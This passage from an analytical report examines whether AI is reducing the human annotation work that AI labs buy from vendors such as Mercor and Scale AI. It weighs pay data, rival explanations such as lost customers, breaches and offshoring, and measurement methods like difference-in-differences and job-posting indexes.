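TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running trained models) as on salaries. The salaries must be those of its few hundred employees, since contractors receive most of its revenue. Some of this computing may help contractors work faster, which would reduce human hours per unit of work even as total hours grew. But Mercor also uses AI to interview applicants, so its inference spending doesn't show how much of the annotation models do.

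### Are experts earning more and generalists less?

Two collections of advertised rates give context for individual job offers. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* estimates pay in early 2026 from the company's own listings and from sites such as Glassdoor and ZipRecruiter. AITraining.jobs compiles *The AI Training Rate Card* by checking the public job boards of many platforms every hour. On December 4, 2026, it found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate.

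| Date | Work | Advertised hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | xAI tutors | $45–100 | Entrepreneur |
| November 2025 | Mercor generalists | $21, then $16 | Business Insider |
| Early 2026 | Entry-level trainers | $12–25 | Mercor |
| Early 2026 | Expert trainers | $75–200 or more | Mercor |
| October 2026 | Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| October 2026 | Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
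| October 2026 | Attorneys | $400 | PYMNTS |
| November–December 2026 | Math and science, open to US residents | $90 (median) | AITraining.jobs |

The highest rates for experts seem to have risen, but the $400 for attorneys is a poor guide to what most lawyers can get. AITraining.jobs compared law roles on 11 platforms, and the median at the best-paying one was $141 an hour. For medicine and nursing, the highest platform median was $180, at Handshake. That is slightly below the $200 that Mercor had offered physicians in the listings gadallon collected, though including nurses may lower the newer figure. Expert pay was still high in late 2026, but these figures don't show that the typical expert earned more than a year earlier.

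Advertised pay can depend more on the platform than on the date. In the typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. For law, medicine and finance together, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners. If Surge posted more jobs one month and Volga Partners posted fewer, the average advertised rate would rise even if neither had changed its pay.

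Mercor's cuts are still the best evidence that pay for generalists has fallen, because the contractors in Business Insider's reporting compared similar work at the same company. The other figures are consistent with flat pay, since Mercor's range for entry-level work in early 2026 includes both the $15 median from the 2025 union survey and the two rates for its Meta projects.

Advertised rates cover only the work that vendors still offer. If models took over half of all rating tasks and vendors still offered the other half at $16, the advertised rate would stay at $16 while generalists' total earnings fell by half.

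### Which stage does the market resemble?

As of mid-2026, the market as a whole had not reached the last stage, in which pipelines need almost no people. Mercor's payments to contractors more than doubled within a year, and Handshake started a business that grew to a headcount similar to Mercor's. Even if other vendors lost work to these two, this does not look like a general collapse in demand for human work.

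It is harder to tell the first stage from a market with no new automation, because spending on experts could grow rapidly in both. The ratio of expert to generalist hours would help, but neither Mercor nor Handshake has divided its 30,000 contractors into the two groups. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. That figure counts people rather than hours, and it would be informative only if Prolific published the same figure for earlier years.

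A shift toward experts could also happen without AI generating or grading any training data. As models improve, generalists find fewer mistakes in the models' answers, so labs learn less from each generalist's rating and buy expert work instead. The linguist who could no longer write questions that the models got wrong lost his job for much the same reason.

Automated training in coding would be the most informative sign of automated research, and vendors were still hiring programmers at the end of 2026. AITraining.jobs compared 18 platforms that advertised software and IT work, more than it compared for medicine, law or finance. The highest median pay on any of the 18 was $110 an hour. In October, recruiters' top rate for software engineers was well below the rates for physicists and attorneys, which could mean that models had taken over more of the work in coding than in law. But attorneys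 can also charge more in their ordinary jobs, and a single month's rates can't show whether programmers' pay or hours have begun to fall.

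## What else could cause the same changes?

Annotators can lose work for many reasons other than AI taking over their tasks. These confounders include a lab running short of money, switching vendors or finding that the last batch of data didn't help. In the best-documented case, Scale AI lost much of its business with AI labs after one of them bought nearly half the company.

### How Scale AI lost its customers

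Scale AI had $870 million in revenue in 2024, most of it from makers of generative AI models. Google, its largest customer, spent about $150 million that year, or 17% of the total, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025).

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang to work on its own AI models, as O'Brien reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025). Competing labs had been giving Scale proprietary data and prototypes of unreleased products, and they now worried that Meta could learn their research plans. Within days Google was talking to other vendors about moving most of its Scale work to them. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI was looking to leave. Sources told Reuters that Google could leave quickly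 because of how vendors write data-labeling contracts.

OpenAI left Scale AI for a different reason. In *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), a spokesperson said the company had begun to wind down the work before Meta's investment because it needed more specialized data than Scale could provide. This is more like what automation would cause, since labs need less simple labeling as models improve. But OpenAI kept buying human work, increasingly from newer vendors such as Mercor.

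Scale's rivals picked up the orders. Ada Derana reported that Handshake's chief executive said demand had "tripled overnight", and that the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both men had reason to exaggerate, but labs were mostly moving their orders to other vendors, and an outsider who watched only Scale would have thought they were abandoning human data.

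A month later, on July 16, 2025, Scale cut 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* (2025). Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told employees in a memo that Scale had expanded its generative AI business too quickly and that market demand had shifted. He also said he hoped to win back customers that had "slowed down work with us", according to The American Bazaar.

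Security problems may also have contributed to the layoffs. Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, notes that in June Scale had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. The layoffs therefore had at least three possible causes besides automation: the lost customers, the earlier over-hiring and the exposed documents. Scale has published nothing that would let an analyst divide the 700 lost positions among them.

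A smaller cut later in 2025 looks more like automation. Scale closed a team of generalist contractors in Dallas and said demand for generalist tasks had fallen as chatbots improved, according to Burnaby House, which relays Business Insider's reporting. Neither xAI nor Mercor had blamed better models for its cuts that autumn. But Scale also called the team a small experiment. It invited the contractors to join Outlier, its online gig-work platform, which suggests it still had some tasks for them.

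In 2026 Scale turned to ordinary companies and governments as customers. In July it hired Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported that Scale's applications business, which builds AI systems for such clients, was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. When Scale named a new finance chief in December, *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (Sina Finance, 2026) listed four of its customers: the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US defense department. Of these, only Meta trains frontier models.

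Then, on December 3, 2026, Scale laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which serves the AI labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company was still investing in the business and restructuring it to suit its customers' changing needs. This explanation would fit almost any cause. The labs might need less human data, or they might be buying it from Scale's rivals or producing it themselves, as Faisal suggests. Scale also laid off its own employees, who help labs refine and evaluate models, rather than the contractors who write and grade most of the data, so the layoffs are weak evidence of how much annotation the labs were buying.

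Scale's total headcount would not have shown most of this history. If 200 people were 14% of its staff, it had about 1,430 employees before the 2025 layoffs and 1,230 after them. Faisal puts the number at roughly 1,300 in mid-2026, so headcount hardly changed in a year when the company was moving away from the work that made it famous. Revenue is no better a guide, because Scale was aiming for more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be a record even if its data business shrank.

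Politics also affects which vendors grow. Scale does not sell data to Chinese labs and has turned down revenue as a result, according to *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026). Mercor hopes to sell to them. If Chinese labs order more data, Mercor may hire more people while Scale does not, and this difference would not reflect how much of either company's work AI can do.

In 2025, the other vendors gained the kinds of work that Scale lost. To show that automation caused Scale's decline, an analyst would need to find that these vendors lost that work too, at about the same time.

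### The Mercor breach

On March 27, 2026, hackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect applications to AI services. They were online for about 40 minutes. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected, and it lost about four terabytes of data, including source code, recordings of job interviews and identity documents, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach may have exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

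Labs were more worried about their training methods. Mercor works for several competing labs, so the stolen files could reveal how each selects and grades its data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated the breach but kept its projects going.

After a breach at Mercor, Meta paused its work with the vendor, and contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. A security failure should appear in the data as a drop to zero within days in one customer's work at one vendor, whether or not a model could do that work. Automation would usually take longer and affect some tasks before others, as it did for the linguist whose output of usable rubrics fell over months.

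茄子 reported that the suspension was still in force in July, yet Mercor had earned more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its total revenue therefore did not show that one of the world's largest technology companies had stopped buying from it. A survey of contractors' online forums could have made the loss of work look larger than it was, because people who have just lost their income have more to post about than people whose projects are going well.

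A long suspension could also lead to automation. A lab that has to manage without a vendor for several months has a reason to try synthetic data, and if that works, it may never return to the vendor. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but if it had, an analyst who attributed the whole loss to the breach would be wrong about the later months.

The breach also led to lawsuits. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, with claims under privacy and labor law, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). In one, contractors say Mercor monitored their computers and shared what it recorded with clients (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*). Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

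Close monitoring affects employment status as well as privacy, because US courts consider how much control a company has over people's work when deciding whether they are employees. If a court reclassified a vendor's contractors as employees, the vendor would owe them the minimum wage and overtime, and keeping idle workers would become expensive. It might then replace 30,000 contractors working 10 hours a week with 10,000 employees working 30. Headcount would fall by two-thirds, but total hours would stay at 300,000 a week. An analyst could recognize this cause by where hiring changed, since a ruling in California would affect hiring there but not in India.

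### Money, purchasing and schedules

A funding shock is a sudden change in the money available to a lab or vendor that is unrelated to how much human work AI training needs. A lab that fails to raise money may cancel data orders even though its models would benefit from the data. A vendor that raises more than it expected may recruit thousands of people before it has work for them.

Most recent examples involve vendors raising money. Mercor raised $350 million in October 2025 and more than twice as much a year later. In September 2026, UniPat, a Chinese data vendor less than a year old, was discussing a round of about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to Huxiu. Such sums can also cause layoffs later if a vendor hires too many people. Droege's admission that Scale had grown too quickly shows how this can happen.

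A lab that is short of money would probably cut several kinds of spending together, including compute and its own hiring, and restore them once it raises more. A lab that automates annotation should keep spending on training while buying fewer human hours. Its purchases of human hours would also stay low after it raised more money, because it would have no reason to pay people for grades that a model produces equally well.

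Labs have also become more selective about the data they buy. Huxiu reports that they now calculate the return on their data purchases and run ablations, comparing models trained with and without a new dataset. Some found that the data they had bought was poor and blacklisted the vendors. In such cases, orders for many kinds of tasks move from those vendors to better ones.

However, an ablation can also give a disappointing result because the model has already learned what the data teaches. From outside, the canceled order looks the same in both cases. The vendor was probably at fault if only its chemistry data stopped helping, but if chemistry data from five vendors stopped helping in the same quarter, the model had probably reached the chemists' level.

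Vendors can reduce human hours without using AI if they sell the same dataset to more than one lab. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told Huxiu that some datasets are exclusive to one lab, while others can go to several buyers, who share the cost of the experts' time. If three labs buy the same 10,000-hour dataset instead of each ordering 10,000 hours of work, annotators lose 20,000 hours, but each lab still trains on as much human data.

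Training schedules cause shorter gaps while labs try out each batch of data, and the next batch may need different people. According to Huxiu, a vendor can't sell a lab the same material twice, so it has to move to a new branch of law after covering one. It might therefore drop its patent lawyers in the same month it hires tax lawyers. An analyst can allow for this by grouping related specialties and comparing periods long enough to include several batches. If lawyers of every kind are still without work after a few training runs, the schedule is no longer a good explanation.

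### Work that moves out of sight

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in Ada Derana that after Meta invested in Scale, many labs wanted to hire annotators directly to keep their data secure. Foody had a commercial interest in this claim because Mercor also sold technology for recruiting annotators, but both the Scale deal and the later breach gave labs good reasons to hire directly. Vendors would then post fewer jobs even though the same amount of human work continued inside the labs. A lab's own job advertisements should show this change, unless the lab gives the work to existing employees.

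Some Chinese labs do part of their data work in-house. Huxiu reports that research teams may label data while they wait for their turn to use the chips. Counts of annotation jobs would not include these hours. ByteDance has merged several of its purchasing and quality-control teams into one department for AI data and safety. But it also bought more from outside vendors in 2026, as did Tencent and Alibaba, so a lab can expand both its own data operation and its outside orders.

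Work can also move abroad. If a vendor buys 10,000 hours a week in the US at $40 an hour, then moves 4,000 of them to a country where it pays $15, its US hours fall by 40% and its average hourly pay falls from $40 to $30. Anyone who saw only those two figures might conclude that AI had taken over much of the work, although people are working as many hours as before.

India was already the largest source of Mercor's experts in 2025, so even specialist work can be done from cheaper countries, but this doesn't show that any particular project left the US. To identify such a move, an analyst would look for new postings abroad for the same tasks. Vendors can't as easily move jobs that require knowledge of American law or a US medical license, so if those jobs disappear along with the rest, cheaper labor abroad is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

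### More people looking for work

Pay can fall even if labs want as much human work as before. If lawyers, designers and programmers lose their ordinary jobs, more of them will apply to train AI, and vendors will be able to fill projects at lower rates.

Mahapatra told Huxiu that he had expected labs to want more highly qualified people, but had not expected so many to be available so quickly. He thought the pandemic had left some of them with spare time and a need for extra income. A large supply of applicants would also help explain Mercor's pay cut in 2025 and xAI's hiring pause in 2026.

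Pay and hours together can distinguish the two causes. If demand for annotators falls, pay and hours should both fall. If more people want the work, pay falls but hours stay the same or rise, because labs buy more labor when it is cheaper. Applications per posting would rise in both cases, so they are less useful than hours.

AI could lower annotators' pay by reducing labs' demand for them or by increasing their supply, and both can happen at once. A copywriter who loses a job to a chatbot and then applies to Mercor adds to the supply. The resulting fall in pay comes from AI's effect on copywriting, so it isn't evidence that labs need fewer people to train models.

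### Comparing tasks inside one vendor

Most of these confounders affect a whole vendor, while automation affects some tasks more than others. An analyst with access to a vendor's records could therefore compare changes in tasks that AI can easily take over with changes in tasks that it can't. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, uses the change in the second group to estimate how the first would have changed without automation.

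In this invented example, a vendor loses a customer in the same quarter that models become good at grading. Grading is the work exposed to automation, and building new tasks is the comparison.

| Work | Monthly hours before | Monthly hours after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading answers | 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.60 |
| Building tasks | 50,000 | 40,000 | 0.80 |

Grading hours fell by 40%, but hours spent building tasks fell by 20% as well. If the lost customer reduced both kinds of work at the same rate, grading would have fallen to 80,000 hours without automation. The estimate is:

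0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

Grading therefore fell by 25% relative to building tasks, and automation might explain that part of the decline. The calculation uses a ratio because the two kinds of work began at different sizes. Economists usually take logarithms first, which turns the ratio into a difference between two differences, so the method is called difference-in-differences.

The estimate is reliable only if the two kinds of work would otherwise have changed at the same rate. An analyst can partly test this by checking whether they did in earlier months. But the lost customer may have bought an unusual mix of work. Suppose it had bought 25,000 of the grading hours and only 5,000 of the hours spent building tasks. Among the remaining customers, grading fell from 75,000 hours to 60,000, a ratio of 0.80, and building fell from 45,000 to 40,000, a ratio of 0.89. Dividing the grading ratio by the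 building ratio gives 0.90. The apparent effect of automation drops from 25% to 10%, so most of it came from the lost customer's mix of work.

Automation can also affect the comparison group. If cheaper grading leads labs to order more data, experts get more hours for building tasks. In the earlier example, where a model took over 90% of grading, generalists lost 82% of their hours and experts gained 82%. Difference-in-differences would give 0.18 ÷ 1.82, or about 0.10, which is a 90% fall. This matches the share of grading the model took over but overstates the 82% fall in graders' hours, so the method is better for measuring changes in human hours per unit than for measuring lost jobs.

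Comparing vendors with each other would be worse. Say Scale and Handshake each have 100 projects, and 30 projects move from Scale to Handshake. Scale now has 70 and Handshake has 130, so Scale has 54% as many projects as Handshake, down from 100%. An analyst who used Handshake as the comparison would find a 46% fall at Scale, although Scale lost only 30% of its projects and the labs didn't cancel any.

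### Removing shocks to whole companies

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses a similar comparison to study young workers. It draws on payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for many US employers, and divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. A simple comparison of occupations could have been misleading, because employers that hire many young programmers might have had a bad year for reasons unrelated to AI.

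Their solution was to compare jobs within the same firm. In simplified form, their model for workers of a given age is:

log of expected employment = firm–group effect + firm–month effect + group–month effect

The firm–group effect accounts for some firms always employing more programmers than others. The firm–month effect accounts for anything that changes all of a firm's jobs at the same rate in a given month, such as a lost contract or a funding round. With both accounted for, the group–month effect shows whether the more exposed jobs changed differently from the less exposed ones across many firms.

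With these controls, they found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, but no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. In an August 2026 update, the three researchers estimated that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

Critics mostly dispute the cause of this gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic began to cut back. If companies cut programmers more than other staff, the shock affects the exposed jobs most, and a firm–month effect can't remove it. Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), also found that the mix of US occupations had already begun to shift in 2021. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors addressed part of this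 in their original paper, where the decline remained after they left out technology firms and computer occupations.

The same model could work for annotation, with vendors in place of firms and kinds of task in place of occupations. A vendor–month effect would absorb much of the effect of a funding shock or a security failure. It would not fully account for the loss of a customer that bought mainly generalist work, as the invented example shows, or a move abroad that affected only simple labeling. To separate those out, an analyst would need records of which customer ordered each task and where the workers were. There are also far fewer large data vendors than employers in ADP's records, so one unusual vendor could change the result.

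### Studying events with known dates

An event study compares what happened after a particular date with what the earlier trend predicted. For example, a vendor whose hours were growing by 4% a month before a funding round should have about 12% more hours three months later if the trend continues. If hours are 30% higher, the round may account for the extra growth. An analyst who repeated this for many rounds could estimate how much hiring usually follows a round, and subtract it before looking for signs of automation.

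Funding rounds are hard to study, though, because companies know about them in advance. Mercor announced its latest round on November 10, 2026. Bloomberg had reported the talks by July 9, when Mercor said it already had at least one formal offer at the valuation it later got, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. If Mercor began hiring more people in July because it expected the money, a study that dated the round to November would treat four months of that hiring as part of the normal trend. Investors also prefer vendors whose orders are already growing, so some of the hiring after a round would have happened without it.

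Meta's investment in Scale and the LiteLLM attack are more useful. Neither resulted from a change in how much annotation labs needed, and most of the people affected did not expect them. They also differ from automation in timing. Suppose a vendor's hours fall by 30% in the week of a breach, stay there for two months, and then fall by another 3% every month. The breach explains the first drop well but the later decline poorly, especially if that decline is confined to tasks that a program can check.

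An event study is little help with causes that have no clear date, such as a growing number of unemployed professionals or a gradual move abroad. The table below lists what could distinguish each cause from automation.

| Rival cause | Why it resembles automation | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding shock | Labs cancel projects and vendors lay people off | Compute spending and other hiring fall too, and recover after the next round |
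| Loss of a customer | One vendor's hours and headcount drop | Rival vendors gain the same kind of work |
| Security failure | Projects stop without a return date | One customer's tasks all stop within days of a known breach, while other customers' work continues |
| Work taken in-house | Vendors post fewer jobs | The lab advertises for annotators or assigns its own staff to the work |
| Move to cheaper countries | Local postings and average pay fall | Postings for the same tasks appear abroad, and work that needs a local license continues |
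| Tighter purchasing | Labs order less data | Poor vendors lose many kinds of work and better ones gain it, or several labs share one dataset |
| Lawsuits over contractor status | The number of annotators falls | The change stops at a legal border, and the remaining people work more hours each |
| Training schedules | Annotators have no tasks for weeks or months | Work returns with the next batch or moves to a neighboring specialty |
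| More jobless professionals | Pay falls | Total hours hold steady or rise |

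## What data exist, and how can platforms be combined?

No public dataset records how many hours of human work AI labs buy, so outsiders must estimate the hours from sources that each cover only some annotators. The fastest sources count job advertisements, which are only loosely related to hours worked. Official statistics cover the whole workforce but barely show annotators.

| Source | What it covers | Delay | Cost | Main bias |
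|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor job boards | Openings that vendors advertise | Hours | Free to read, but old listings disappear unless someone saves them | Vendors may advertise before they have work, or fill projects without advertising |
| General job sites | Advertisements from many employers | Days | Subscription for bulk data | Recruiters' copies, and job titles that don't mention annotation |
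| Professional profiles | The jobs people list online | Weeks to months | Subscription for bulk data | Few side jobs and short projects |
| Layoff notices | Large layoffs of employees | Often none | Free | No contractors |
| Company accounts | Revenue, and sometimes contractors' pay | Months | Free if published | Private companies choose what to disclose |
| Worker surveys | Hours, pay and waiting time | Months | High | Depends on who recruits the respondents |
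| Worker forums | Paused projects and pay cuts | Hours | Free | People who lose work post more |
| Official statistics | The whole workforce | A month to over a year | Free | Annotators missing or counted under other jobs |

Vendor job boards are the best starting point because they are public and change daily. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* combines the boards of 60 platforms and listed 4,968 openings on December 5, 2026. But the number of openings doesn't measure the number of workers sought, since one opening can be for a single physicist or for hundreds of raters.

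Vendors can also hire without advertising. Huxiu reports that a few days after Mercor canceled Katya's first project, it emailed her an offer for another, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. The more people a vendor has already interviewed, the more projects it can fill this way, so its job postings could fall even as its contractors work more hours.

General job sites cover more employers. Lightcast, a company that sells labor market data, collects US postings from more than 51,000 job boards and company websites, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the American Economic Association's Committee on Economic Statistics. The committee warns that such data overrepresent large, digitized businesses and take work to standardize. Lightcast counts a posting as an AI job if it lists at least one AI skill, and the list of skills changes every year,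 according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*. The count could therefore rise because the list got longer.

Revelio Labs and LinkedIn can count the people who list a company as their employer in their online profiles. This works fairly well for a vendor's own staff, but contractors may list their main job instead, or leave "AI trainer" on a profile long after the work has stopped.

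Layoff notices leave out independent contractors, whom the US WARN Act doesn't protect. The Act generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. When Scale AI cut both employees and contractors in July 2025, a notice could have covered only the employees.

Total pay to contractors is the closest public substitute for hours worked. Mercor has published a few figures, but at irregular intervals and usually to advertise its growth. These figures are more useful for checking an index of job postings than for building one.

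### Why official statistics miss annotators

Payroll data cover people whom a company pays as employees. They would have included xAI's tutors, but they leave out Mercor's 30,000 contractors. Contractors can be missing even when a lab hires them itself. Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist*, a job advertisement from a Canadian AI lab, offers a 12-month contract for at least 16 hours a week as an independent contractor. Tax records don't fill the gap either, because in most cases online labor platforms don't count as employers and don't have to report what their workers earn, according to Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*

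Household surveys include contractors, but they mostly measure whether someone has any work. Kässi and Lehdonvirta point out in *Online Labour Index* that a person usually counts as employed after one paid hour in the survey period, so taking a second job online doesn't change their employment status.

Many annotators have another job. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) includes a survey of 914 US annotators on Outlier, Scale AI's gig-work platform. Outside annotation, 23% had a full-time job, 12% had a part-time job and 15% were self-employed. About half of the respondents would therefore still count as employed if all annotation work stopped.

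Surveys that record occupations have a further problem, because annotation isn't one occupation. A lawyer who writes rubrics could be recorded as a lawyer, a writer or a data worker. Kässi and Lehdonvirta put image classification in the same group as data entry and customer service, which is reasonable for simple labeling but not for other annotation work. Job titles can also hide annotation work. The job newsletter aitrainer.work carried a Mercor advertisement for real estate sales agents, and only the description showed that they would be working for an AI lab.

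Business surveys don't solve this. The AEA committee notes that they generally don't collect data by occupation, while household surveys collect little about a person's employer, so neither can easily identify lawyers who work for data vendors. Large business surveys also take a year or more to prepare. The Census Bureau has a faster one, with responses from more than 150,000 businesses and results about a month after collection. But it asks whether businesses use AI, not whether they pay people to train it.

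### Finding a small workforce in job postings

Job descriptions contain the detail that occupation codes lack. CSET has used them to find another small workforce, the people who build AI systems. For *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita searched Lightcast's US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. They found 1.6 million AI postings, whereas CSET's older method, which counted whole occupations, would have produced a count of 80 million from the same data.

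Experts first labeled 1,023 postings by hand, based on title and duties rather than just the listed skills. They included any job that clearly contributed to building AI systems. If the contribution was uncertain, they included the job only if it clearly required technical AI skills. This left 230 AI development jobs.

Hand-labeling enough postings to train a classifier would have taken too long, so Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita wrote more than 60 rough rules. Some looked for phrases, such as "build machine learning pipelines". Others used a language model to judge the duties, for instance to distinguish a business analyst who helps develop an AI product from one who builds dashboards. A program combined the rules into a label for each of 50,000 postings, based on where they agreed and disagreed. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all 485 million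 postings.

The same method could find annotators if its rules were changed. One of CSET's rules excludes postings with titles like "attorney", but vendors now recruit attorneys to train models. Rules for annotation would have to select postings by duties, such as ranking model outputs or writing prompts and rubrics.

A classifier that looks for something rare is also hard to check. CSET tested its classifier on 108 hand-labeled postings. It found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs, but also wrongly included 7 of the other 63, or 11%. At that rate, it would have wrongly included more than 50 million of Lightcast's postings. It selected only 1.6 million in total, so its error rate on ordinary jobs must be far lower, but the test doesn't show how many of those 1.6 million are correct. To find out, an analyst could read a random sample of the selected postings.

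CSET's next step would not work for annotators. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated that there were about 519,000 AI developers by assuming that AI developers made up the same share of employment in each occupation as they did of job postings. But if 2% of advertisements for lawyers were for AI training, we couldn't infer that 2% of lawyers trained AI, because a single advertisement might recruit hundreds of them for a few hours a week.

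### Oxford Economics' estimate of the market

Oxford Economics, a consulting firm, put the US market for data annotation at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024. It calculated this range by taking 33% of two estimates of worldwide revenue, because market-research reports put the US share at about a third. The higher worldwide estimate, $15.1 billion, is the average of several market-research firms' estimates. The lower one, $8.2 billion, is the sum of the published revenues of companies in the industry. Oxford Economics calls the lower estimate conservative because some significant companies don't publish their revenues.

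The range is therefore the gap between two methods rather than a margin of error, and the true figure could lie outside it. It is also too wide to show most changes. At the 25% annual growth that Oxford Economics assumes, the market would take almost three years to grow from the bottom of the range to the top.

The estimate also covers much more than AI labs' purchases, including data for self-driving cars and medical imaging. A US share of one third seems low for the labs' part of the market, since most of the big buyers are American. If a lab stopped buying human grades altogether, these totals would probably change little.

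The forecast of $10.3 billion to $19.0 billion by 2030 also provides no evidence about automation. Oxford Economics got it by applying a market-research firm's 25% growth rate to its own 2024 figures.

The study also estimates that the industry supported nearly 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the US in 2024. Oxford Economics calculated this from Scale AI's data and its own estimate of the market's size. At the midpoint of that estimate's range, $3.8 billion, each opportunity corresponds to about $19,000 of revenue. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 comes to about $41,000 a year for each of its 30,000 weekly contractors. At that ratio, the same market would need only about 93,000 people. The difference may arise partly because more people work at some point in a year than in any one week, but Scale's ratio also may not fit the rest of the industry.

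Oxford Economics states that Scale AI commissioned the study. Scale benefits if policymakers see annotation as a large source of flexible work, and the study encourages them to support the industry. That is a reason to check which people the survey reached, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Oxford Economics wrote the questions in consultation with Scale and emailed them to randomly chosen Outlier annotators in October 2025, three months after Scale had stopped working with 500 contractors. People who had left the platform had little chance of being included.

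In that survey, 91% said flexibility had attracted them to the work, while most respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey spent hours each week waiting for tasks. Both results could be accurate, since a company's mailing list and a union's network reach different people. Neither survey can show a trend unless someone repeats it with respondents recruited the same way.

The Outlier survey helps convert the number of annotators into hours of work. Three in ten respondents worked less than 10 hours a week and 9% worked 40 or more. Taking the middle of each range gives an average of roughly 20 hours, so 1,000 annotators like these would do about as much work as 500 full-time employees.

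### The Online Labour Index

The closest precedent for an index of annotation jobs is the Online Labour Index, which Kässi and Lehdonvirta launched at the University of Oxford in 2016 to measure online freelance work. They listed 40 platforms and chose the five most visited that they could collect data from. These five received about 70% of all visits to such platforms, a share that stayed roughly the same each time they checked.

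A program repeatedly downloaded the vacancies on each platform and counted a vacancy as new the first time it appeared. This count missed other platforms and any jobs that opened and closed between two downloads, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta published an index, with May 2016 set to 100, instead of the number of vacancies. If the share they miss stays the same, the index grows at the same rate as the market. Postings drop every weekend, so they also published a 28-day average.

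The Online Labour Index can't measure annotation directly. It includes Amazon Mechanical Turk but doesn't separate the labeling there from other clerical work, and it doesn't include vendors such as Mercor. It also counts projects and tasks rather than people, according to Gig Economy Data Hub's *Online Labour Index*.

In April and May 2017 it rose by a third, from 105 to 140, and then fell back. Kässi and Lehdonvirta attribute the rise to simultaneous marketing campaigns by several platforms. An annotation index could show a similarly misleading jump if a data vendor that had just raised money recruited heavily.

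Postings on data vendors' boards are also weaker evidence of demand than those in the Online Labour Index. On a site like Upwork, the customer posts the job and usually has work that needs doing. At Mercor, the vendor posts the job, sometimes to build up a pool of experts before any lab has placed an order.

### One job, several listings

Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that fewer than 1.5% of vacancies on freelance sites in August 2016 appeared on more than one platform. Duplicate listings are probably more common in annotation, where recruiters such as Crossing Hurdles also advertise vendors' jobs. Some platforms also republish listings from others. OpenTrain AI's *The #1 Platform for Finding Machine Learning AI Training Jobs* advertises a feed of jobs from more than 20 platforms, and AITraining.jobs includes OpenTrain AI among the platforms whose pay it compares. An analyst who added OpenTrain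 AI's feed to the vendors' own boards could count the same job twice.

Duplicate listings distort a trend only if their share of all listings changes. If each opening appears on an average of 1.2 boards one month and 1.5 a few months later, the number of listings rises by 25% with no change in the number of openings.

An analyst can remove many duplicates by following each application link to the hiring company, then merging listings with nearly the same text, pay and date. However, this can also merge separate openings. For example, Cohere's advertisement for annotators with data science skills appeared under a second listing number with the same text, and an outsider can't tell whether Cohere reposted the job or wanted another person. The safest approach is to calculate the trend with and without such cases to see whether it depends on how the analyst treats duplicates.

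Text matching won't detect duplicate listings if a lab gives similar orders to several vendors. Suppose a lab wants 100 chemists and asks three vendors to find them. Each vendor writes its own advertisement without naming the lab, so the job boards appear to show three projects. If the lab then gives the whole order to one vendor, two of the three listings disappear although the lab still wants 100 chemists.

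### One person, several accounts

Counts of registered workers are even less reliable than counts of openings. Kässi and colleagues estimated that online freelance platforms had 163 million registered profiles, but only about 19 million had ever gotten work. In the surveys they used, workers were active on 1.83 platforms on average, and 48% used only one. Dividing 19 million by 1.83, to adjust for people counted on more than one platform, gives about 10 million people.

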